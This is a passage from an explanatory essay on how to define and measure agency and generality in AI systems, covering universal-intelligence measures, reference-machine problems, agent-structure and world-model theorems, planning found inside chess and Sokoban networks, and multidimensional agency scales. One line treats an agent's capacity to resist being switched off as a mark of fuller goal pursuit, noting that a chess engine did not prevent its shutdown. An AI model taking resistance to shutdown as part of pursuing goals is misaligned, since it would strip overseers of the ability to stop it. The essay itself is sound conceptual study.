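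Legg and Hutter also disagree with Yudkowsky about resources, which they deliberately leave out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. They accept that a system could score highly by using an impossibly large table of stored answers, and they don't regard this as an objection because they care only about what the system can do.

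### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the computer that runs the program, just as the length of a text depends on the language. On another reference machine with chess built in, chess could take 2 bits and the button game 5. The perfect chess player's score would then rise from 0.031 to 0.25, overtaking the system with half marks in everything, even though neither system had changed.

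Changing the reference machine can change the weights only by a limited factor. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines can add no more to an environment's complexity than the translator's length. But each bit can change a weight by a factor of two, so a 100-bit translator could change it by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can affect how systems rank. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems and simple reference machines, but they don't prove it.

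*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious the problem can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI plans with the same kind of weights that the measure uses, so it too has a reference machine. It achieves the highest possible Υ if its machine matches the measure's, but with a different machine its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

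In one of their proofs, they construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI therefore scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however foolishly it behaves afterwards.

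Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can follow gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. Their example is a policy of doing nothing. They give heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the system does nothing, but gives no further reward once the system acts. A computer can also follow a chess engine's policy, so the engine gets almost the highest possible intelligence score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

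These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Allowing only natural machines would exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt was to derive a stable distribution over universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to require short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose that standard.

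A limit on translator length would still exclude some of the worst cases. Leike and Hutter estimate that the more complicated a policy is, the longer the translator into a machine rigged in its favour must be. A limit might therefore rule out a machine rigged for a chess engine, whose policy takes a long program to describe, but would be less likely to rule out one rigged for a policy of doing nothing.

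Equal weights wouldn't solve the problem either. Hibbard (2008) argues that the measure can be unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way. He also adapts the measure to simpler, finite machines and proves a "no free lunch" result. Such results generally show that if all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average, because each success on one problem is matched by a failure on another. Calling one system more general than another therefore always requires judging which environments matter more. The second view can still be right, but its supporters have to defend their weights.

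### From the definition to a test

No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. *Universal Intelligence* suggests generating programs at random, letting the system act in the environments they produce, and combining the results with the appropriate weights. Testers could instead work through the programs in order, starting with the shortest, which carry the most weight. They would need to be able to reset the system, or it might learn how they were listing the environments.

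Legg and Joel Veness ran a test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They wrote the environments in a very small programming language and used them to compare several learning algorithms. In their version, environments with reversed rewards balance the originals, so a system that acts at random gets a neutral score instead of the undeserved credit that random button-pressing earned in the example above. In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that starts with simple, brief tasks and adjusts their complexity and length to the system's performance. The testers can stop at any time, and the estimate improves the longer they continue.

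An older test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder one, with a complexity of 12, runs a, a, z, c, y, e, x and continues with g, because it alternates between two simple patterns. The complexity measure includes a program's running time, which makes it possible to compute. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that it tests prediction but not action, so it leaves out what matters most for agency.

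A chess engine would probably score zero on all of these tests because it can't read the questions. Someone could write software to present each environment as a chess position, but the engine would still only look for checkmate. The result would confirm that its policy is narrow, which is already known. These tests are more useful for comparing systems that can learn.

### How much experience a skill takes

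In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score reflects their efforts and is weak evidence of how well the system could handle something new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A system rates higher the less experience or built-in knowledge it needs to master the tasks, and the further those tasks are from anything it has prepared for.

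Suppose two chess programs both reach an Elo rating of 1500, one after 500 practice games and the other after 50 million. They are equally skilled, but the first needed only a hundred-thousandth of the experience. By Chollet's standard, that makes it much more intelligent, provided it wasn't built with more chess knowledge than the second.

The trained AlphaZero chess player is highly skilled but acquires no new skills, so its efficiency by this standard is zero. The learning algorithm that produced it does acquire skills, but it needs an enormous number of practice games. A person needs far fewer games to become a reasonable player, although she starts with much more general knowledge, which any comparison must also take into account.

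That accounting is difficult because Chollet's formal definition uses algorithmic complexity to measure knowledge, experience and the novelty of a task, so it can't be computed exactly either. He also doesn't try to cover every possible environment. He recommends comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do, using only basic knowledge that everyone shares, such as how objects behave. He published a set of grid puzzles, ARC, on this principle, and its successors are now among the main tests of transfer. Restricting the tasks this way avoids the worst of the reference-machine problem, because people can inspect the choice of tasks, but the tests then explicitly measure generality by human standards.

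### Whether breadth has anything to do with agency

Someone could accept all of these measures of intelligence or competence and still deny that they measure agency. Suppose the person who plays chess in the evening loses the use of her legs. She can now achieve fewer goals in many environments, so she is less competent in the ordinary sense, but she is no less intelligent and no less of an agent. Breadth can also exist without much agency. Natural selection has produced hives, dams and brains, but few people would call it an agent. A program might learn to classify new kinds of pictures from very few examples, and so be very efficient in Chollet's sense, without trying to bring anything about.

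Legg and Hutter's framework has a good answer to the first example. It treats the agent as only the policy, so the legs can be counted as part of the environment. When the person loses the use of them, she moves to an environment in which some actions no longer work. Υ already includes such environments, so her score stays the same. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, saying that a highly intelligent system should be able to build a wooden wagon if it wanted to "and had hands". This allowance doesn't help a chess engine much. Even with hands and a camera, it couldn't build a wagon, because its policy only turns chess positions into moves.

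This answer separates intelligence from the body, but it doesn't connect breadth with agency. The best argument for connecting them is that pursuing a goal involves finding another way to achieve it when the usual way fails. Many obstacles come from outside the domain in which a system normally pursues its goal. A person who badly wants to win a chess tournament will find another route if her train is cancelled, and will object if someone tries to take her queen off the board. A chess engine can respond only to obstacles that take the form of chess moves. The engine that played Kasparov did nothing to prevent him from switching it off, although it would have lost the game if he had. On this argument, breadth is part of pursuing a goal in the world, so the engine's pursuit of victory is at best incomplete.

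The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the second view needs. It requires an agent to have many ways of pursuing one goal, but not to be competent at many goals or in every computable environment. A chess engine already deals with many obstacles, since its opponent creates a new one at every move, and there are always obstacles that people can't foresee or understand. Supporters of the second view therefore have to decide how far outside its usual domain a system must cope to count as an agent, and any answer depends on where they draw the boundaries between domains.

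## The view that internal planning and world models decide the matter

Suppose two chess programs always choose the same moves. One works out where each move would lead and plays the one with the best prospects. The other looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. We can predict both programs' moves equally well by assuming they aim to win, so the first view treats them alike. On the third view, only the program that works out the consequences is an agent, because nothing in the other program connects a move with what follows from it.

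*Agent*, a short statement of the view, lists five parts of an agent: a boundary with its environment, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of its values, and a mechanism such as planning or search that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The parts may be mixed together, and a system may have them only to some degree.

Defenders of this view need to explain why a system's internal processes matter if its behaviour is the same. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, argue that anyone who infers agency only from behaviour in effect defines agency as behaviour, and can no longer distinguish an agent from a good imitation. They add that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards. The poker example gives their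 argument too little support, because the player's results over a few thousand hands would show her skill without anyone examining her thinking.

*Behavior versus structure* gives a more practical reason. A system that behaves like an agent in some situations may stop doing so in others, but one with an agent's structure should continue to do so. The two chess programs match only in positions the table includes. In other positions the table has no answer, but the planner can still calculate one as long as its world model remains correct.

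### Changing the effects of actions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a test by defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability

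0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse starts to choose left, the location of the cheese was part of the reason for its choice. A mouse that went right out of habit would keep going right. The experimenter can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and a cheese-seeking mouse should adapt to that too.

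The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. Even a perfect agent can't adapt to something it has no way of knowing, so moving the cheese secretly for a single trial wouldn't test anything.

The definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' calculation could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. This seems a little unfair, since "stays where it is" describes the rock more simply than any goal does. Their stronger criticism is that a goal can't shorten the description of a single choice between two options, because that description is already so short. The causal test still works in that case, because even a single choice may change when its effects do.

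By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed once training ends. They regard it as a discovery that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

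One way to test a chess engine is to change the rules so that forcing stalemate wins the game instead of drawing it, as in one of the variants that Tomašev and colleagues studied. Without retraining, a network that goes straight from a position to a move will fail this test, because it will keep avoiding stalemate when it is ahead and so miss easy wins. If its developers retrain it under the new rule, it will learn to aim for stalemate, so the training process passes.

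A conventional engine that searches ahead is harder to classify. Its program includes the rules and the value of each result. If someone edits the program to raise the value of stalemate, the engine will steer towards stalemate as soon as its search finds one, without any training. It will adapt only partly, because its estimates of unfinished positions will still reflect the old rule. Whether it passes depends on whether the edit counts as telling the engine about a change or as making a different engine. The first description seems more natural, because the rest of the program stays the same and a person would also have to be told about the new rule.

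These results don't quite establish the third view, because the test still concerns behaviour, even if that includes behaviour in situations that never arise. A lookup table with a separate volume for every variant of chess, and an instruction to use the one that matches the current rules, would pass the test for all those variants. To rule out such a table, supporters of the view must either inspect the system or show that no table could be large enough.

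Later definitions add requirements about a system's internal workings. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the causal definition and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Systems can meet all three requirements to varying degrees. A thermostat has no model of outcomes and can't adapt. A self-driving car models how steering affects its position, and a robotic gripper can also adjust its policy after a failed grasp. A person can abandon her whole strategy and try another. By these criteria, a conventional chess engine has an excellent model of outcomes but adapts poorly.

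Kagan and colleagues are stricter about adaptation. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it processes information, though they don't claim that this is sufficient. A program that calculated every consequence perfectly by a fixed procedure would apparently not qualify, which is odd if agency consists in choosing actions for their consequences.

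### Whether good behaviour requires an agent inside

The agent structure problem is whether a system must have a world model and a planner to behave well in many environments. If it must, then such behaviour would be evidence that a system has both. According to *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the problem in 2019, and it became better known when John Wentworth described his version.

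Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, considers a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states. He hopes to prove that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process. By "search" he means a part of the system that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for achieving it, rather than a procedure that tries every possible action. This part interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan. He gives "no credit" for proofs that a system only behaves *as if* it had a world model and a search process.

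On this definition, even a chess engine's search may not qualify, because it accepts any position but its goal is always to win. Wentworth's version of the third view therefore includes some of the breadth that the second view requires, but that breadth is in the goals one component can take, not in the environments where the whole system succeeds.

The obvious objection to any such proof is that a lookup table can also produce good behaviour in a small domain. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, so a table with the best move for each would fit in a thin book. For chess, using the estimate of 10^42 positions given earlier, a computer filling in a billion rows a second would need about 3 × 10^25 years to complete the table.

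Tables grow even faster when the right action depends on everything the system has observed so far. With ten possible observations at each step, a table needs ten billion rows to cover every sequence of ten steps, and 10^20 rows for twenty. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that even an efficiently compressed table keeps growing as it gains entries, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter than the table.

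Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, outlines a possible theorem based on the size of these tables. It considers every policy run in every environment of some class. It first discards the policies that perform badly, and then those whose descriptions exceed a certain length, which removes the huge tables. Altair hopes that the remaining policies must have more and more agent structure as the running time and the required performance increase. The length limit must still leave room for a real agent, because no ten-line program achieves very much.

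The environments must also be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall will always reach the exit without a map or a plan. There are infinitely many such mazes, so the number of environments matters less than whether some simple trick works in all of them.

Nobody has yet proved a theorem of this kind. Altair says the idea isn't even a conjecture yet, because its main terms, including the degree of agent structure, lack definitions. Some policies may also perform perfectly without any agent structure. A length limit rules out tables, but a policy that meets the limit could still be a compact set of rules of thumb.

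A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a further difficulty by describing a program that plans without ever storing an overall picture of the world. The program improves its plan in small steps. At each step it generates many possible models of the world, checks how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan, giving the most weight to the models that fit best. It should end up with the same plan as a program that first settles on one description of the world and then plans with it. The commenter concedes that this method would generally need more computation, and suggests that the interesting question is whether the most efficient programs must separate modelling from planning.

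Another of the commenter's examples is a factory that makes simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and builds more like them. The factory gets better at collecting the resource, but it is hard to say where its world model is. The improvement is slow, so the engineers could speed it up by training a program to predict how each design will perform, then searching for designs that it predicts will do well. The factory would then clearly have a world model and a planner. This suggests that a separate model may be a way to save time and materials, which fits the argument about tables.

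### Finding a world model from choices alone

Richens and colleagues prove a narrower result about the agents described earlier, which succeed at every goal up to depth n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities, each the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Together these probabilities make up a world model, because they are enough to simulate the environment.

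The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. For example, a robot might face a drawer that sometimes sticks, so that each pull opens it with an unknown probability P. The robot's goal is *either* to raise its left arm and then have the drawer open on at most k of 25 pulls, *or* to raise its right arm and then have it open on more than k. The robot closes the drawer after each success. It can't affect how often the drawer opens, so it should choose the likelier alternative, and the arm it raises shows which one it chose.

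The experimenter repeats the question with increasing values of k. As k grows, the better bet changes from "more than k" to "at most k", so the robot must switch somewhere near the typical number of openings in 25 pulls. If it switches at k = 12, the experimenter estimates P as 12/25, or 0.48.

A robot with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is nevertheless limited:

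|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The depth n is 51 in the drawer example. Each of the 25 pulls adds two steps, getting to the closed drawer to pull it and then getting the required result, and raising an arm adds one more. The table shows the limit for several cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
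| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.0067 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper reduces the largest error by a factor of ten. If the goals are deep enough, we can estimate P quite accurately even from a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. But when P is 0.001, the error can be almost seven times as large as P itself, so a competent agent may contain very little information about rare events.

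The formula bounds the error in the worst case, and the estimate is often much more accurate. If P is 0.5 and there are 25 pulls, the chance of at most 11 openings is 0.345 and the chance of more than 11 is 0.655. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must therefore bet on more than 11. At k = 13 the odds are reversed, and it must bet on at most 13. It must switch bets at k = 12 or 13, so the estimate will be 0.48 or 0.52.

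Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They varied how much experience the agent had of the environment and retrained it ten times to check that the results were stable. At every level of experience, the agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore works under weaker conditions than the proof requires, at least in a very small environment.

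They also prove a negative result for agents that seek only immediate outcomes. To have the best chance of opening the drawer on the next step, a robot only needs to know that pulling works better than pushing. It would pull whether that worked 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent, as long as pushing worked less often. Even if the robot always chose correctly, its choices would be consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each individual probability. In this framework, an agent needs a world model only for goals that take several steps.

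How much this helps the third view depends on what "contains" means. The method uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table that made the same choices would reveal the same world model. Richens and colleagues accept that their result shows the information is present, not that the agent plans with it. By Wentworth's standard, their result is still about behaviour. He also requires a theorem to allow for hidden features of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues assume the agent can observe the whole state of its environment.

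### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption by extending the proof to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, the robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. It would pick the better bet half the time, which would be good enough, and its choices would reveal nothing about the drawer.

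Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original goals have many alternatives, such as the 5,200,300 different orders in which a drawer can open exactly 12 times in 25 pulls. The new goals have only two, such as having the drawer open once, or having it stay shut seven times in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers having the drawer stay shut seven times in a row to having it open once, but prefers having it open once to having it stay shut eight times in a row. Then P, the chance that a pull opens the drawer, must be at most (1 − P)^7 and at least (1 − P)^8, which puts it between about 0.19 and 0.20. As the goals get deeper, the largest error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

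Cifuentes explains why the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, even if the agent can't observe it, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first choice the agent can act at random until it happens to meet the conditions. It needs intelligence only to calculate which bet is better. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

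The result also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can pursue such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about what lies behind its observations. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes another approach to hidden states and concludes that competent agents need both a belief-like memory and information that predicts what they will observe.

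### Many goals and changed environments

In all these theorems, "general" means able to pursue many goals in *one* environment, so a robot that met every condition in its own workshop might be unable to achieve any goal in the corridor outside.

The theorems don't cover an ordinary chess engine, because it has only one goal, so nobody can offer it bets. It still has a world model, because its programmers wrote the rules of chess into it.

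A system that could reach any chess position on request might count as general in the theorems' sense, even if it couldn't play draughts. The theorems assume that every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true within a single game, because captured pieces don't return and pawns never move backwards. But if a new game starts whenever one ends, the same positions can recur. The opponent would also have to play each reply with a fixed probability, and have some chance of playing the replies that lead to the requested position. One could then infer both the rules and the opponent's habits from the system's choices. A transition that the rules forbid has P = 0, for which the formula allows no error.

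Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study what an agent must know to cope when its environment changes. Suppose a walker checks a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella, because she has noticed that low readings usually come before rain. If a child pushes the needle down, the low reading no longer predicts rain, and she should ignore it. To know this, she must understand that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. In notation, she must distinguish P(rain | low reading) from P(rain | do(low reading)), where "do" means that somebody set the reading from outside.

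Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes the best decision after every change in a large family must have learned the causal relations that matter for its goal, except in a few finely balanced environments. The family includes fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and making such changes at random. In the proof, they mix two changes in different proportions and find the mixture at which the agent's best decision switches. They use these mixtures to work out the probabilities and causal links. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can make good decisions after such changes.

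This theorem is closer to the second view than the 2025 theorem is, because it concerns changes in the environment. But it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as taking an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather. It doesn't cover chess, where every move changes the board. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results together that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a single environment. Knowing how often low readings and rain occur together could be enough to pursue those goals, but it wouldn't show which causes which.

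### Inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers can also look for planning inside trained networks. Chess is a good test because some networks play very well without an explicit search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* trained networks on ten million games, with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish for every legal move. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

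A chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations can't be relying on a table of stored positions, since a game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. But Stockfish produced those evaluations by looking ahead, so the network learned to reproduce the results of a search. The network's chess rating doesn't show whether it looks ahead itself or recognises patterns that usually lead to good results.

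Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this question in another network, the one used by the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines its network with a search, but they studied the network alone. They concentrated on positions with a single best line of play, and changed the network's internal information about one square at a time. Changing the information about squares involved in later moves of that line had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate move. Some parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple program could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92 per cent accuracy.

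The prediction alone would be weak evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses. The finding that changing this information changes the network's choice of move is much stronger evidence. It shows that the choice sometimes depends on what the network represents as coming next, which is roughly what the third view requires. The network still may not compare many possible futures, as a conventional engine does, or look ahead in every kind of position.

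Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more complete evidence in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had programmed the network to plan, but the researchers found that it represented, for each square, the directions in which it was going to move and push boxes. It built these plans in a way that resembled searching forwards and backwards at once. When the researchers altered the plans inside the network, its behaviour changed to match. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

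On the third view, the Sokoban network is a much better candidate for an agent than a lookup table that makes the same moves, although it plays only one game. *Agents are dangerous* argues that an agent with general-purpose search can aim at anything its world model can represent, so the model also limits what the agent can try to bring about. The Sokoban network's plans are about squares and boxes, and a chess engine's are about positions on a board, so neither can plan for anything outside its game.

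## The view that agency and generality are separate properties

The Sokoban network makes plans, but only about boxes in one game. On the fourth view, agency and generality are separate properties, so the network's narrowness doesn't make it any less of an agent. It is an agent with a very small range, and so is a chess engine. A system could also have an enormous range and hardly pursue goals at all. Calling something a "general agent" therefore places it on at least two scales, much as calling it "tall and heavy" does. People can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about the threshold on each scale.

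*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, likewise suggests treating agency as having several dimensions instead of looking for one definition. This approach requires choosing the dimensions and showing that they can vary separately.

### Agency without a scale for range

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The table describes a lower and a higher level for each of the first four.

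| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Assuming that the system has goals helps to predict it | It calculates the value of each action from the value of the likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | It starts to act without a prompt | It also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in |
| Efficacy | It controls a physical or virtual environment while people supervise | It achieves its goals in the physical world without human help |
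| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |

Intentionality means acting for reasons. A system has it if it holds beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals.

The lower level of goal-directedness is essentially Dennett's test. Dung treats it as necessary for agency, so a robot that moved entirely at random wouldn't be an agent, even if it started by itself and had large effects. Experimenters can test for the higher level in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing. If the rat presses less often, it was choosing the action for its outcome, and if it carries on as before, it was acting out of habit.

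Dung gives a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness. A conventional engine seems to reach the higher level of goal-directedness, because it stores the rules separately from the values of positions and uses both to choose a move. Its score for planning is less certain, because Dung counts planning towards agency only if the system has learned which steps are useful. AlphaGo learned to judge positions and simulates continuations, so it has some planning ability on this account. An engine with entirely hand-written evaluation rules might score nothing for planning, however far ahead it looked, which is an odd result. The learning requirement seems to measure how much of the behaviour comes from the designers, which the autonomy dimension already covers.

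A language model can handle a far wider range of tasks than a chess engine. But Dung argues that a model without added software lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it and produces only text, which a person must then act on. This argument doesn't apply to a model that runs for hours with access to tools.

None of Dung's five dimensions of agency measures the range of tasks a system can do, so a system that wins at one game does not score lower for failing at every other. Dung says that planning, efficacy, autonomy and intentionality are conceptually independent of one another. Dung also expects long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence, so the two may nearly always occur together even if they are separate in principle.

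### Scales for range

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to grade AI systems on range as well as skill. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper's framework has six levels of performance, each divided into narrow and general. Narrow systems perform a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

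The upper levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is judged against that of fluent adults. "Competent" systems match at least the 50th percentile of these adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Virtuoso" systems the 99th. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso system. The leading chatbots of 2023 counted as general but only "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. They were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code.

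Morris and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system works, so a planner and a lookup table that perform equally well get the same level. They also grade autonomy separately, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, and treat it as a feature of how people and the system interact. A system could therefore reach the top level of general performance without pursuing any goal of its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the framework as a first step and proposes a more detailed breakdown of human cognitive abilities.

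Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality has more than two levels. On their scale, a system at level 0 can do nothing. Level 1 is mastery of a single task, such as one game, and level 2 covers closely related tasks, such as several board games. Level 3 requires success in domains that call for different abilities, level 4 in most areas of human thought, and level 5 in all of them.

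Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add three more scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much control a system has with the kind of environment it controls, so the same control counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity runs from one simple goal to goals that the system must break into many subgoals and balance against one another. At level 5, the system also generates its own goals. They apply the scales to four older systems.

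| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The self-driving car is a good example for the fourth view. It scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality.

Unlike Dung, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a core property of agency, which affects how the systems rank. Dung suggests that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. With generality included, this rule ranks only three of the six pairs in the table: Claude and the car outrank AlphaGo, and Claude outranks ChatGPT-3.5. The car outranks neither language model because it is narrower. If we leave out generality, the car outranks all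 the other systems, and only AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 remain unranked against each other.

The scores are judgements, and some are debatable. AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the game and can't change the rules. But it controls the result of the game almost completely, and comprehensive control of a simulated environment would score 3.

The autonomy scale has a more serious problem, because its levels refer to how many tasks a system performs. Level 1 describes a system that automates a single task, which seems to fit AlphaGo, but AlphaGo scores 3 because it plays without supervision. If performing more tasks raises a system's autonomy score, autonomy and generality will rise together by definition. Researchers would need to reword the scale before using it to test whether the two vary separately.

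### Broad ability without a broad agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a collection of AI systems could do almost anything without containing, or forming, a single agent with broad goals. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each system performs a bounded task for a client. In an EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explains that "comprehensive" replaces the "general" in AGI because people take AGI to mean an agent. The model includes agents, but as products that provide particular services.

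Translation is one of Drexler's main examples of how broad knowledge can serve a very narrow goal. A system may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but if its developers optimise it for quality and economy, it will use that knowledge only to translate. Its task ends with the last sentence of the text, so acquiring money or influencing the reader would serve no purpose.

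To cover many tasks, the collection of services must send each request to a suitable service. If none exists, other services develop one. Drexler also breaks development into bounded tasks, such as interpreting the client's request, suggesting a design and testing the result. A collection that included development services could build a player for a new game, unlike three AlphaZero networks joined by a selector switch.

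Drexler rejects the objection that a collection of rational systems will act like one large rational agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that a system with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler argues that the consistency requirement is very easy to meet, since a system that acts only once, or never, can't be inconsistent. The utility function doesn't have to cover anything beyond the present task, and a group of rational systems doesn't have to share one. A client can ask one service for a plan and a rival service to find faults in it, which would make little sense if the two services were a single agent.

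Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent with broad goals, and that such an agent might emerge by accident. His argument shows that broad ability doesn't logically require such an agent, but it doesn't show that developers will avoid building one.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of the report, Drexler concedes that language models weaken part of his case. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model can translate, summarise and write code. He also thinks that general agents may be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people will probably build them. But he points out that developers routinely adapt broad models to focused tasks. His expectation that breadth would come from assembling narrow parts has therefore held up less well than his claim that a broad system can work towards narrow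 goals, and the fourth view needs only that second claim.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that being able to complete long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same property. He uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. It doesn't need feelings or any particular internal workings.

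One of Soares's examples is chess. A program that can win no matter how its opponent plays can reliably steer the board towards checkmate. These are two descriptions of the same ability, so it makes no sense to imagine the program keeping its skill but losing its "want". Soares mentions chess as a partial exception among the AI systems of the time, which were generally bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. He thought these were more or less the same fact.

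His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A long task, such as a large engineering project, requires a system to bring about a particular, hard-to-reach outcome in a world that it can't fully observe.
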